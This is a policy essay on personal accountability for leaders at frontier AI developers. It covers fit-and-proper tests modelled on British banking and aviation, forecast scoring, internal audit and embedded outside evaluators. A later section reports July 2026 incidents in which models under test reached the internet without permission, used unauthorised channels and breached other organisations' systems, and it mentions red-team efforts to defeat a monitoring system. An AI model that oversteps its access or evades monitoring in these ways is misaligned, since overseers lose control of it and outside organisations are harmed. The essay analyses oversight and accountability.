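| Instrument | Is a particular person responsible? | Must that person be competent? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes: executives own and monitor the risk, and the company chooses them | Owners must be "suitable"; only testers and outside evaluators have listed qualifications | An oversight body, internal assurance, usually outside evaluators, and the AI Office |
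| California's SB 53 | No | No | The attorney general can seek fines, and directors receive staff reports every quarter |
| New York's RAISE Act | Senior staff, in the bill of June 2025 | Not in that bill | A state office, with fines, from January 2027 |
| California's AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | Only auditors, who would have to enrol | No exam for auditors, and nothing on executives | The state would take reports of auditors' misconduct |
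| White House Accord | No, though six executives signed it | No qualifications reported | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee, with no penalty for leaving them out |

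## Could a regulator approve technical leaders, as it approves bankers?

No current AI law makes a developer prove that its head of research is competent. British banks and European airlines must prove that the people they choose for certain posts are competent, and their regulators can reject a candidate. This check, called a fit-and-proper test, examines whether a named person has the competence and integrity the post requires.

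### How Britain approves senior bankers

Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. A parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers escaped accountability for the 2008 crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The regime is run by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that tries to keep banks and insurers safe and sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how the approval process works and how often candidates fail.

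The bank must first be satisfied with the candidate's qualifications, training, competence and character, and must ask all relevant employers from the past six years for a reference that covers past conduct. It then applies to the regulators for approval. A statement of responsibilities lists what each senior manager answers for, and the bank keeps a map of how its managers' duties fit together. Chief executives, heads of finance, and the chairs of the board and its main committees all need approval.

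The regulators' staff review the application, with help from senior advisers and specialists, and interview about 5% of candidates. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected anyone. Firms can withdraw an application they expect to be refused, and they probably withdrew some of the 98 for that reason. Even if they withdrew all 98 for that reason, the regulators turned away only about 8% of the candidates whose cases ended that year.

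Less senior staff whose work could do significant harm don't need the regulators' approval. Their employer assesses them and certifies every year that they are still fit and proper.

After a failure, the regulators ask whether the responsible manager took "reasonable steps" to prevent it, and they can fine or ban one who didn't. The PRA opened investigations into 26 people between January 2016 and late 2020. One later case concerned a technical leader. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023, five years after the failure, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank's main supplier was ready.

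The government wants to halve the burden of the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) says the government will remove annual certification from the statute and let the regulators write a more flexible replacement. Firms had complained of thousands of repeated assessments, and several said the certificate had become a formality. For some senior posts, firms will be able to check candidates themselves and will only have to notify the regulators. A minority of respondents objected that regulators are more objective than employers, and that a firm might appoint someone unsuitable under pressure from its parent company.

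After ten years' experience, Britain is keeping its statements of responsibility and its approval of the most important managers, but dropping much of the routine checking of people below them. The first rule changes took effect in April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026), but the larger ones need an act of Parliament.

### How aviation approves its post-holders

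Under European rules, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, an airline has an accountable manager with overall responsibility for running it. *ORO.AOC.135 Personnel requirements*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), also requires the airline to nominate people to manage flight operations, crew training, ground operations and the continuing airworthiness of its aircraft.

Aviation authorities look for different things in different posts. The CAA's *GM2 ORO.AOC.135(a) Personnel requirements* says the person in charge of flight operations should have practical experience of applying safety standards, but it allows exceptions for people with comparable experience who can do the job effectively. The test for an accountable manager is more about power. The Civil Aviation Agency of North Macedonia's *OPS CHK 004 Nominated persons qualification review Checklist* (2026), which follows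 the European rules, tells inspectors to check that this manager knows the regulations and controls enough money. An accountable manager who isn't the chief executive must have direct access to the person who is.

The airline supplies most of the evidence. The form in the CAA's *Management Personnel* covers the nominee's relevant qualifications and work experience. For some other aviation posts, the CAA also wants a plan showing that the nominee has enough time for the job, and a declaration from the accountable manager that the nominee is competent. Airlines put their post-holders' names and duties in the operations manual, and two airlines can't normally share a post-holder.

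The national authority checks these people when it first certifies the airline. Later changes may need its approval in advance, according to the training company Sofema Aviation Services (2021). Authorities don't appear to publish how often they refuse nominees or how often airlines withdraw them, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the check is.

If an inspection finds a serious problem, the authority acts mainly against the airline, by demanding corrections or limiting or suspending its certificate. An airline that can't fly loses money every day, so it has a strong reason to replace a manager who caused the problem. A British bank can keep trading for years while regulators investigate one of its executives.

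### Better decisions or clearer blame?

In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said that the British regime had improved behaviour. The PRA warned readers to be cautious about these results because it was asking firms it regulates whether its own rules worked. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, adds that the survey covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms under the regime. That is a smaller problem than the possible bias, because 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 reasonably well, but surveying more firms would not remove the bias if they wanted to please their regulator.

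The Banking Standards Board, a separate body, surveyed bank employees, who had less reason to flatter the PRA. The share who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The regime may have caused some of the rise, but the mix of people surveyed changed, and there was no similar group of banks outside the regime for comparison.

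All these surveys were about behaviour and responsibility, and none shows that banks made better loans or avoided more disasters. The PRA also looked at pay. It found that firms had cut bonuses after nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018, but it couldn't show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more common. About 70% of its supervisors said that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account, so there is better evidence that it makes individuals answerable than that it improves their decisions.

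Formally assigning responsibility could still improve some decisions at an AI developer. In 2023 it was unclear who led OpenAI's research. If the company had needed to file a statement of responsibilities for each research leader, Sam Altman would have had to choose who led it, and anyone he told otherwise could have pointed to the document.

### An illustration: the head of research

The following statement is an illustration for an invented AI developer. It combines the British statement of responsibilities with aviation's emphasis on practical experience.

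A statement of responsibilities for a head of research could say that this person decides which training runs on frontier models start, continue and stop, and answers for the conditions of those runs, including network access and monitoring. The head of research would send any test result that suggests a model may have crossed a danger threshold, in full, to the chief executive and the board's safety committee within two working days. They would not decide on release, but would give the person who does a written opinion that includes any disagreement among the research staff. They could delegate a training run to a named person, but would remain responsible for choosing that person and checking the work.

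The second item covers what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026, when nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. An investigator with this statement would know to ask the head of research what they had done to find out the model's abilities before leaving it unmonitored. That would make it much easier to assign responsibility, but the statement would have prevented the attack only if the head of research had expected the question and asked it beforehand.

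A regulator could ask a candidate for the following evidence.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| An account of a large training run the candidate led, including a mistake and how long it took to notice | Technical knowledge, and candour about errors | Researchers from a government testing institute or a university |
| A one-hour interview about an unfamiliar test report with a hidden flaw, such as test questions that had leaked into the training data | Whether the candidate can tell a safe model from a bad test | People who test models for a living |
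| Records of two hard decisions, showing what the candidate knew at the time | Judgement under uncertainty | A panel that includes an accident investigator |
| References from every employer in the past six years, saying whether the candidate ever hid, softened or acted on a bad result | Willingness to deliver bad news | The regulator's own interviewers |
| A list of shares, other posts and working hours | Conflicts of interest, and enough time for the job | The regulator's ordinary staff |

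The references may be the most valuable item, because a legal duty would give developers a reason to be frank with rivals about their former researchers. In the PRA's survey, 85% of firms said the references they received were always or mostly good enough to use. But some firms were nervous about hiring anyone with a critical comment on file. If AI developers reacted the same way, one honest mistake might make a researcher unemployable, which would encourage others to hide their mistakes.

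Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, would probably fail this test, since he had never led the training of a frontier model. But he isn't a head of research, and his job is closer to that of an airline's accountable manager, who needs authority, money and a good understanding of the rules. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, would be the nominated expert. A regulator could approve somebody like Wang on condition that a qualified chief scientist stayed in post under him. British regulators can attach conditions to an approval, but they rarely do, because this requires formal notices that carry a stigma. The government plans to let firms apply for conditional approval themselves, which would avoid the notices.

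### Objections and replies

AI has no agreed body of knowledge. An airline's nominee can study a book of rules, but AI methods change too fast for such a book. A regulator could reply that the interview in the table tests reasoning about evidence more than knowledge of particular methods, and that aviation already accepts comparable experience in place of standard qualifications. This reply justifies approvals better than refusals, because a rejected candidate would want to know which standard they had failed to meet. Without an agreed standard, the regulator would probably refuse only people who were obviously unfit.

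Qualified examiners are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, argues that most of what such a regime would need doesn't exist yet, including institutions to assess models. Lawfare warns that a badly designed licensing system could create a "technically incompetent agency".

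Approving leaders would take much less work than testing models. Suppose eight developers each have five posts that need approval, and people stay for two years on average. The regulator would receive about 20 applications a year, whereas the PRA handled 1,360 in a year. If three experts each spent three days on every application, the work would take 180 working days a year, which is less than one full-time job. Finding independent experts would be harder than finding enough of them, because the field is so small.

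Developers would complain about delay. British regulators have three months to decide whether to approve a senior manager, and the government wants to shorten this to two. In the latest quarter with figures published by April 2026, the FCA decided 94.7% of applications within two months, and the PRA decided 98%. Two months is a long time in this field, and a candidate waiting for approval may accept an offer elsewhere. OpenAI's heads of preparedness left the post so quickly that two months would have been a large part of each one's tenure.

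A vacancy doesn't have to stop the work, though. British rules let a stand-in cover an unexpected absence for 12 weeks without approval, and a regulator of AI developers could allow the same. The regulator would approve the person, not each model, so an approved head of research could start a training run without asking the regulator. A developer that knew a change of leader would take two months might plan for it better and reorganise its safety posts less often.

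The test could also protect established companies from competition. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law, because doing so could look like "moat digging" (Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure*). A government could avoid much of this problem by exempting small companies, as California's SB 53 largely does.

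An approval regime would find it hard to avoid favouring a certain kind of person. Several of those who gave evidence to the PRA saw a risk that firms would nominate people who resembled earlier candidates, to make approval easier. The PRA replied that it wanted a variety of backgrounds. The temptation would be stronger at AI developers. If the regulator required experience of leading a frontier training run, nearly every eligible candidate would come from a handful of companies, and many would share the same blind spots.

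Finally, credentials could replace judgement. British firms complained that their annual certificate had become a formality, which shows how this happens. Somebody who has to assess thousands of people will look for boxes to tick. A regulator with 20 candidates a year could interview all of them at length. But a board might then stop questioning a chief scientist the regulator had approved, even though the directors see how he or she behaves in every dispute and the regulator may have seen only one good interview.

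These objections are weakest against a narrow version of the idea. A regulator could require a statement of responsibilities and full references for perhaps five posts at each large developer, interview every candidate, and refuse only those who were clearly unfit. This would rarely change who got the job, but it would establish who was in charge of what, and employers would learn things from the references that they currently have to guess. A more ambitious version, in which officials chose between two respectable researchers, would require better measures of technical judgement than regulators have.

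### Has anyone proposed it?

No proposal published since 2025 appears to involve a regulator approving AI developers' leaders individually. The main proposals are to examine models or companies.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), which polices American stockbrokers. Developers would give it their models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued a month earlier for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the legal power to block unsafe models. Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* reported that the Trump administration has considered a plan similar to Hassabis's.

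Both agencies that Hassabis and Amodei chose as templates also test people. Finra makes stockbrokers pass exams, and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses pilots. The published accounts of the two plans mention no equivalent requirement for whoever approves a model's release.

American senators have discussed making AI developers prove that they take reasonable precautions, and letting the government send in auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The requirement to take precautions resembles the British duty to take reasonable steps, but it would apply to the company rather than to an individual. British financial regulators came closer to a personal duty when they asked whether senior managers at financial firms should have a separate responsibility for AI. Respondents opposed the idea, according to Corporate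 Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability*, and it would have covered firms that use AI, not the developers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls for a named person who can overrule a frontier AI system, and a count of how often that person does so, but it doesn't propose that a regulator approve the person.

The nearest proposal comes from Tsetis (2026), who argues in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that AI executives should face personal legal consequences if they knowingly release a seriously dangerous system, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems. Tsetis co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements, and says that being personally liable for its products made him look for risks that were not on any checklist. He now invests in Anthropic and xAI, so his proposal would burden the leaders of companies he partly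 owns, though he also expects it to help those companies win customers' trust.

Personal liability would not require examiners or delay appointments. But it applies only after harm has occurred, and in Tsetis's version it depends heavily on what the executive knew. A leader who had seen a warning but failed to understand it could truthfully say he hadn't known of the danger. A fit-and-proper test is supposed to find that kind of incompetence.

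## Can a leader's technical judgement be measured?

A regulator or board that wants to keep incompetent people out of these posts needs a way to recognise competence. Checking how well leaders predict test results and how they reach their decisions is more promising than looking at how their past decisions turned out. An AI developer makes so few big decisions, and bad ones so often do no visible harm, that outcomes are weak evidence of a leader's judgement.

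### Why outcomes are a poor guide

Suppose a careless release has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident, and a careful one has a 2% chance. A leader who makes six careless releases in a year has a 53% chance of avoiding a serious incident that year, compared with 89% for a leader who makes six careful ones. A board that judged leaders only by results would therefore be satisfied with about half of the careless leaders and blame about one in nine of the careful ones.

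A longer record would help, but it would have to be very long. Suppose someone can eventually rule each decision right or wrong, and a board wants to know whether a leader is right 90% of the time or only 80%. The board starts by assuming 80%. It accepts the higher figure only if the leader's record is so good that someone who was right 80% of the time would match it less than 5% of the time (a one-sided 5% test). It also wants an 80% chance of recognising a leader who really is right 90% of the time (80% power). The number of decisions it needs is roughly

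n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots, 0.4 and 0.3, measure how much luck affects a single decision by each kind of leader. The numerator is about 0.911. Dividing that by 0.1 and squaring the result gives 82.9, so the board needs about 83 independent decisions, and the leader has to be right in at least 73 of them. Comparing two leaders, instead of one leader with a fixed standard, would take about 157 decisions from each.

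At six major releases a year, a leader would take nearly 14 years to make 83 decisions, and none of OpenAI's three heads of preparedness seems to have lasted even one year. A single year's record is almost useless for distinguishing a leader who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time. The first has a 26% chance of getting all six decisions right and the second has a 53% chance, so even a perfect year is only about twice as likely under the better leader.

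Measuring a leader's judgement is harder than the calculation suggests. Successive models share data, methods and staff, so one mistaken belief can spoil several decisions, and 83 related decisions are less informative than 83 independent ones. Somebody also has to determine whether each decision was right, which is often impossible. For example, if a leader delays a model because it might be dangerous, nobody finds out what an earlier release would have done.

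### Scoring forecasts

Leaders also make many smaller judgements that turn out right or wrong within days. Before a test, a head of research can write down the probability that a model will reach a certain score, or that outside testers will get past a safeguard. Anyone can then check the forecast against the results.

The Brier score measures how close such forecasts were to what happened. An event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. For each forecast, the scorer takes the difference between that number and the stated probability, and squares it. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

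Here are three invented forecasts by two leaders, A and B.

| Forecast | A's probability | B's probability | Did it happen? | A's squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model will stay below the warning score on a hacking test | 90% | 100% | Yes | 0.01 | 0 |
| A gain on a small model will hold on one ten times larger | 70% | 100% | Yes | 0.09 | 0 |
| Testers will fail to get past the safeguards in a week | 60% | 100% | No | 0.36 | 1 |
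| Brier score (average) | | | | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Both leaders expected all three things to happen and were right about two, so counting right answers doesn't distinguish them. B has a much worse Brier score because B was wrongly certain about the safeguards. This matters at an AI developer because a leader who is 60% sure that a safeguard works has more reason to order further tests than one who is certain.

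Leaders can't expect to score better by pretending to be surer than they are. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely expects a squared error of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.25 if they say 90%. Forecasts also accumulate much faster than releases. A developer that asked each leader for 20 forecasts on each of five models in a year would have 100 forecasts per leader, although forecasts about the same model would not be fully independent.

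Scores are comparable only if everyone forecasts the same events, because a leader can get a better score by picking easy questions. A leader may also be able to influence the result. If a head of research has predicted a low score on a hacking test, they benefit if the testers don't try hard, so the testers shouldn't know the forecast or depend on the forecaster for their pay.

Brier scores are also nearly useless for rare disasters. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year. If it doesn't happen, his squared error will be 0.0016, against 0.0001 for someone who said 1%, and nobody will know which estimate was closer to the truth. Brier scores measure technical knowledge and part of judgement under uncertainty, but they can't show whether a good forecaster would have the nerve to delay a launch after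 a bad result.

### Reviewing how someone decided

A reviewer can examine a single decision without waiting to see how it turns out. The reviewer should mainly ask whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time, but also whether anyone objected and whether the person deciding heard the objection in a form they could use. Before the GPT-4o update in 2025, for example, the people who approved the launch heard about the testers' doubts, but only as a vague feeling that something was off.

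Such a review depends on records, written before the result was known, of the options, the evidence, the objections and what would have changed the decision. Even then, a reviewer who knows that a disaster followed will tend to find the warnings obvious. A company can reduce this problem by also giving reviewers a random selection of decisions that went well, and by hiding outcomes from reviewers where possible.

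METR (2026) published a review of this kind in May. METR examined the section on AI systems that do AI research in Anthropic's report on the risks from its models, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up in AI research.

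This criticism would be sound even if Anthropic were right about the risk. A speed-up does seem to have followed. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Both figures are very uncertain. METR thought the pace could have risen by anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

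A review of the process can still miss poor judgement. Leaders who know that someone will read their records can learn to write good ones, and a reviewer without technical knowledge may accept a well-written argument for a bad decision.

### The case for internal audit

Someone has to carry out these reviews regularly, with access to the records and independence from the leaders under review. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposes giving much of this work to internal auditors, who are company employees but report to the board. His paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), starts from a model common in banks that divides responsibility for risk into three lines.

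The first line is the people who make and sell the product. They are responsible for the risks it creates, so at an AI developer they would include the head of research. The second line helps them manage those risks and challenges them when necessary, which is roughly what a safety team or a chief risk officer does. The third line, internal audit, tells the board whether the first two are working. A chief risk officer might report that a model's risk is low, and the head of audit would then tell the directors how far to trust the method behind that report. The European Code of Practice divides responsibility in a similar way.

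Schuett wants auditors to examine how a company chooses its tests, since it may never have tested for a particular danger. Auditors could also use early results to predict later ones. If the predictions were often wrong, decision-makers would learn to trust the tests less. Researchers who want to launch a model may play down a worrying result without realising it, so auditors could sit in on their discussions and question how they interpret the results.

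Auditors would also check whether the company was following its own safety framework. A pause is extremely expensive, which gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. The auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether people had seriously considered a pause or had only gone through the required steps. Staff who feared retaliation could report their doubts to the auditors, who could take the matter to the board.

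Internal audit is a good way to find out whether bad news reaches the chief executive and the directors. For ten past launches, an auditor could compare the testers' first report with what they received and see how the wording had changed. An outsider would struggle to do this, and the managers who summarised the reports have no reason to.

Schuett concedes that executives and senior researchers may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and that audits can delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so he wants external auditors and testers as well. The benefits also depend on the individuals involved, and few people know both AI and auditing, so he suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. He adds that there was no established method for auditing a frontier developer, and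 that any method might soon be out of date.

Schuett also says it is difficult to know what, if anything, internal auditors would have changed at OpenAI in 2023, when directors felt that Sam Altman had withheld information from them. Studies in other industries have linked internal audit with stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to hire good auditors. He acknowledges a concern from research on external auditing that a company may gain more from being seen to have auditors than from anything they do.

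When Schuett wrote, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit team. Six of them have since signed the White House Accord, promising to audit their controls internally.

### What reviewers learned from the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had gained access to other organisations' computer systems. Reviews after a failure usually get more attention and better access than routine ones, so these cases are a good test of how much reviewers can learn about the people in charge.

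OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, with a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings had contributed to the incident. In late May, one team had seen a model reach the internet without permission and communicate through an unauthorised channel. The leaders who dealt with the outage in early July did not know how significant this observation was when the tests resumed.

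This account and the 27 June alarm reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) together show at least four moments when someone could have acted differently.

| Moment | What people at OpenAI knew | What a reviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | The company already monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests | Who decided that the tests needed less monitoring, and did anyone object? |
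| Late May | One team had seen forbidden internet access | Whom did the team tell, and what did that person do? |
| 27 June | A security tool had raised an alarm, and staff on call decided not to stop the test | Had they heard about the events of May? |
| Early July | The models had caused an outage | Who approved the restart, and what evidence did they ask for? |

Who was at fault depends on the answers. If the leaders who restarted the tests had never heard about the events of May, their decision may have been reasonable given what they knew. The fault would then lie with whoever set up the reporting, or with the manager who heard the warning and did not pass it on. OpenAI's summary does not name any of these people. At the end of August, the company said it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

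OpenAI also worded its admission in two ways. In its technical report, as quoted by Axios, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it wrote that they "should have". Only "should have" is a judgement on the people involved, and "with hindsight" weakens it, because a fair reviewer has to ask what they should have done given what they knew at the time.

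OpenAI was clearer about monitoring, saying its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company may have improved that system since July, so this doesn't show exactly how much warning its leaders gave up by leaving the tests unmonitored. But it had used similar monitoring elsewhere and could have extended it to these tests.

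The choice of test was also questionable. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that models stuck on these tasks caused much of the trouble. Some tasks had no legitimate solution. Someone who had looked through the earlier results could have removed the suspicious tasks or given the models a safe way to stop.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside investigation at OpenAI by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. Their agreement covered seven questions, mostly about what the models did, why they did it, and whether they tried to hide it.

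None of the seven questions was about management. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the main topics left out: whether the safeguards were effective, how far the breach extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. So although the public has an outside account of the models' behaviour, its only account of the leaders' decisions comes from OpenAI.

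The terms also limited the investigators' independence. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, apart from the cases it marked. It stood by those conclusions, but admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its drafting and editing choices. This effect on METR's choices is a good reason not to rely on investigators who need an invitation.

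The Decoder reported that METR has called on developers to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated for their underlying causes, ideally by independent researchers.

OpenAI changed its rules after the incident. It promised clearer instructions on when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the outcome depends less on the judgement of whoever is on duty.

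Outsiders later tested part of this response. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. OpenAI had excluded its planned repairs from the August investigation, so the October test extended what it let outsiders examine.

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* gives the company's explanation. Three models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that researchers could measure their abilities, and a configuration error in another organisation's test environment gave them unintended access. Anthropic resumed outside cybersecurity testing under new controls, which it described on 31 August.

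The configuration error explains the accident, but not who was responsible for it. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards, so a reviewer would want to know who at the company had to confirm that the environment was sealed, and how they checked.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI developers and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator already working at the company could see what people knew at the time of an incident, while an investigator who arrives afterwards has to reconstruct it.

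Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built.

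The publication terms are stronger than those OpenAI gave METR in August. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and can remove only information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic has put its outside evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

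Anthropic compared the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme look stronger than it is, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, also objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Even if they can read everything, six people will have time to read only a small part of it. They would probably do better to follow a few important decisions from beginning to end than to try to cover the whole company.

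METR's finances give it some independence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. But METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would lose much of its value as an evaluator if they stopped inviting it.

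By the start of December 2026 there was little published work by which to judge the embedded teams. METR had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it was already doing such reviews before its team moved in. METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's progress also appeared on 5 November. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this project had begun well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it.

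METR had good access for the speed report: about 11 weeks, interviews with staff, and data on unreleased Anthropic models. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal, Infobae reported. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

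This argument is reasonable, but it would justify hiding a great deal. The embedded team's stricter terms may not solve the problem either, because one of the agreed exceptions covers how the models are built, and Anthropic also regards information about computing power and training as sensitive. METR's new right to criticise a removal will matter most when the removed evidence concerns a decision that embarrasses the company.

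OpenAI moved more slowly, signing its agreements with outside assessors only in November, and gave them less access. Critics have described limits on talking to staff and reading internal messages. Those limits would make it hard to find out whether a warning had reached the person making the decision, the step that failed in July.

Neither company has said that its evaluators will assess individual leaders, and METR's reviews in October and early November were about risks, monitoring and the pace of research. But METR's team at Anthropic could ask to follow one release from the first test report to the final approval. It could collect the leaders' forecasts before each test, record who objected and what happened to each objection, and publish its findings some months after the launch, when there would be less commercial reason to remove them.
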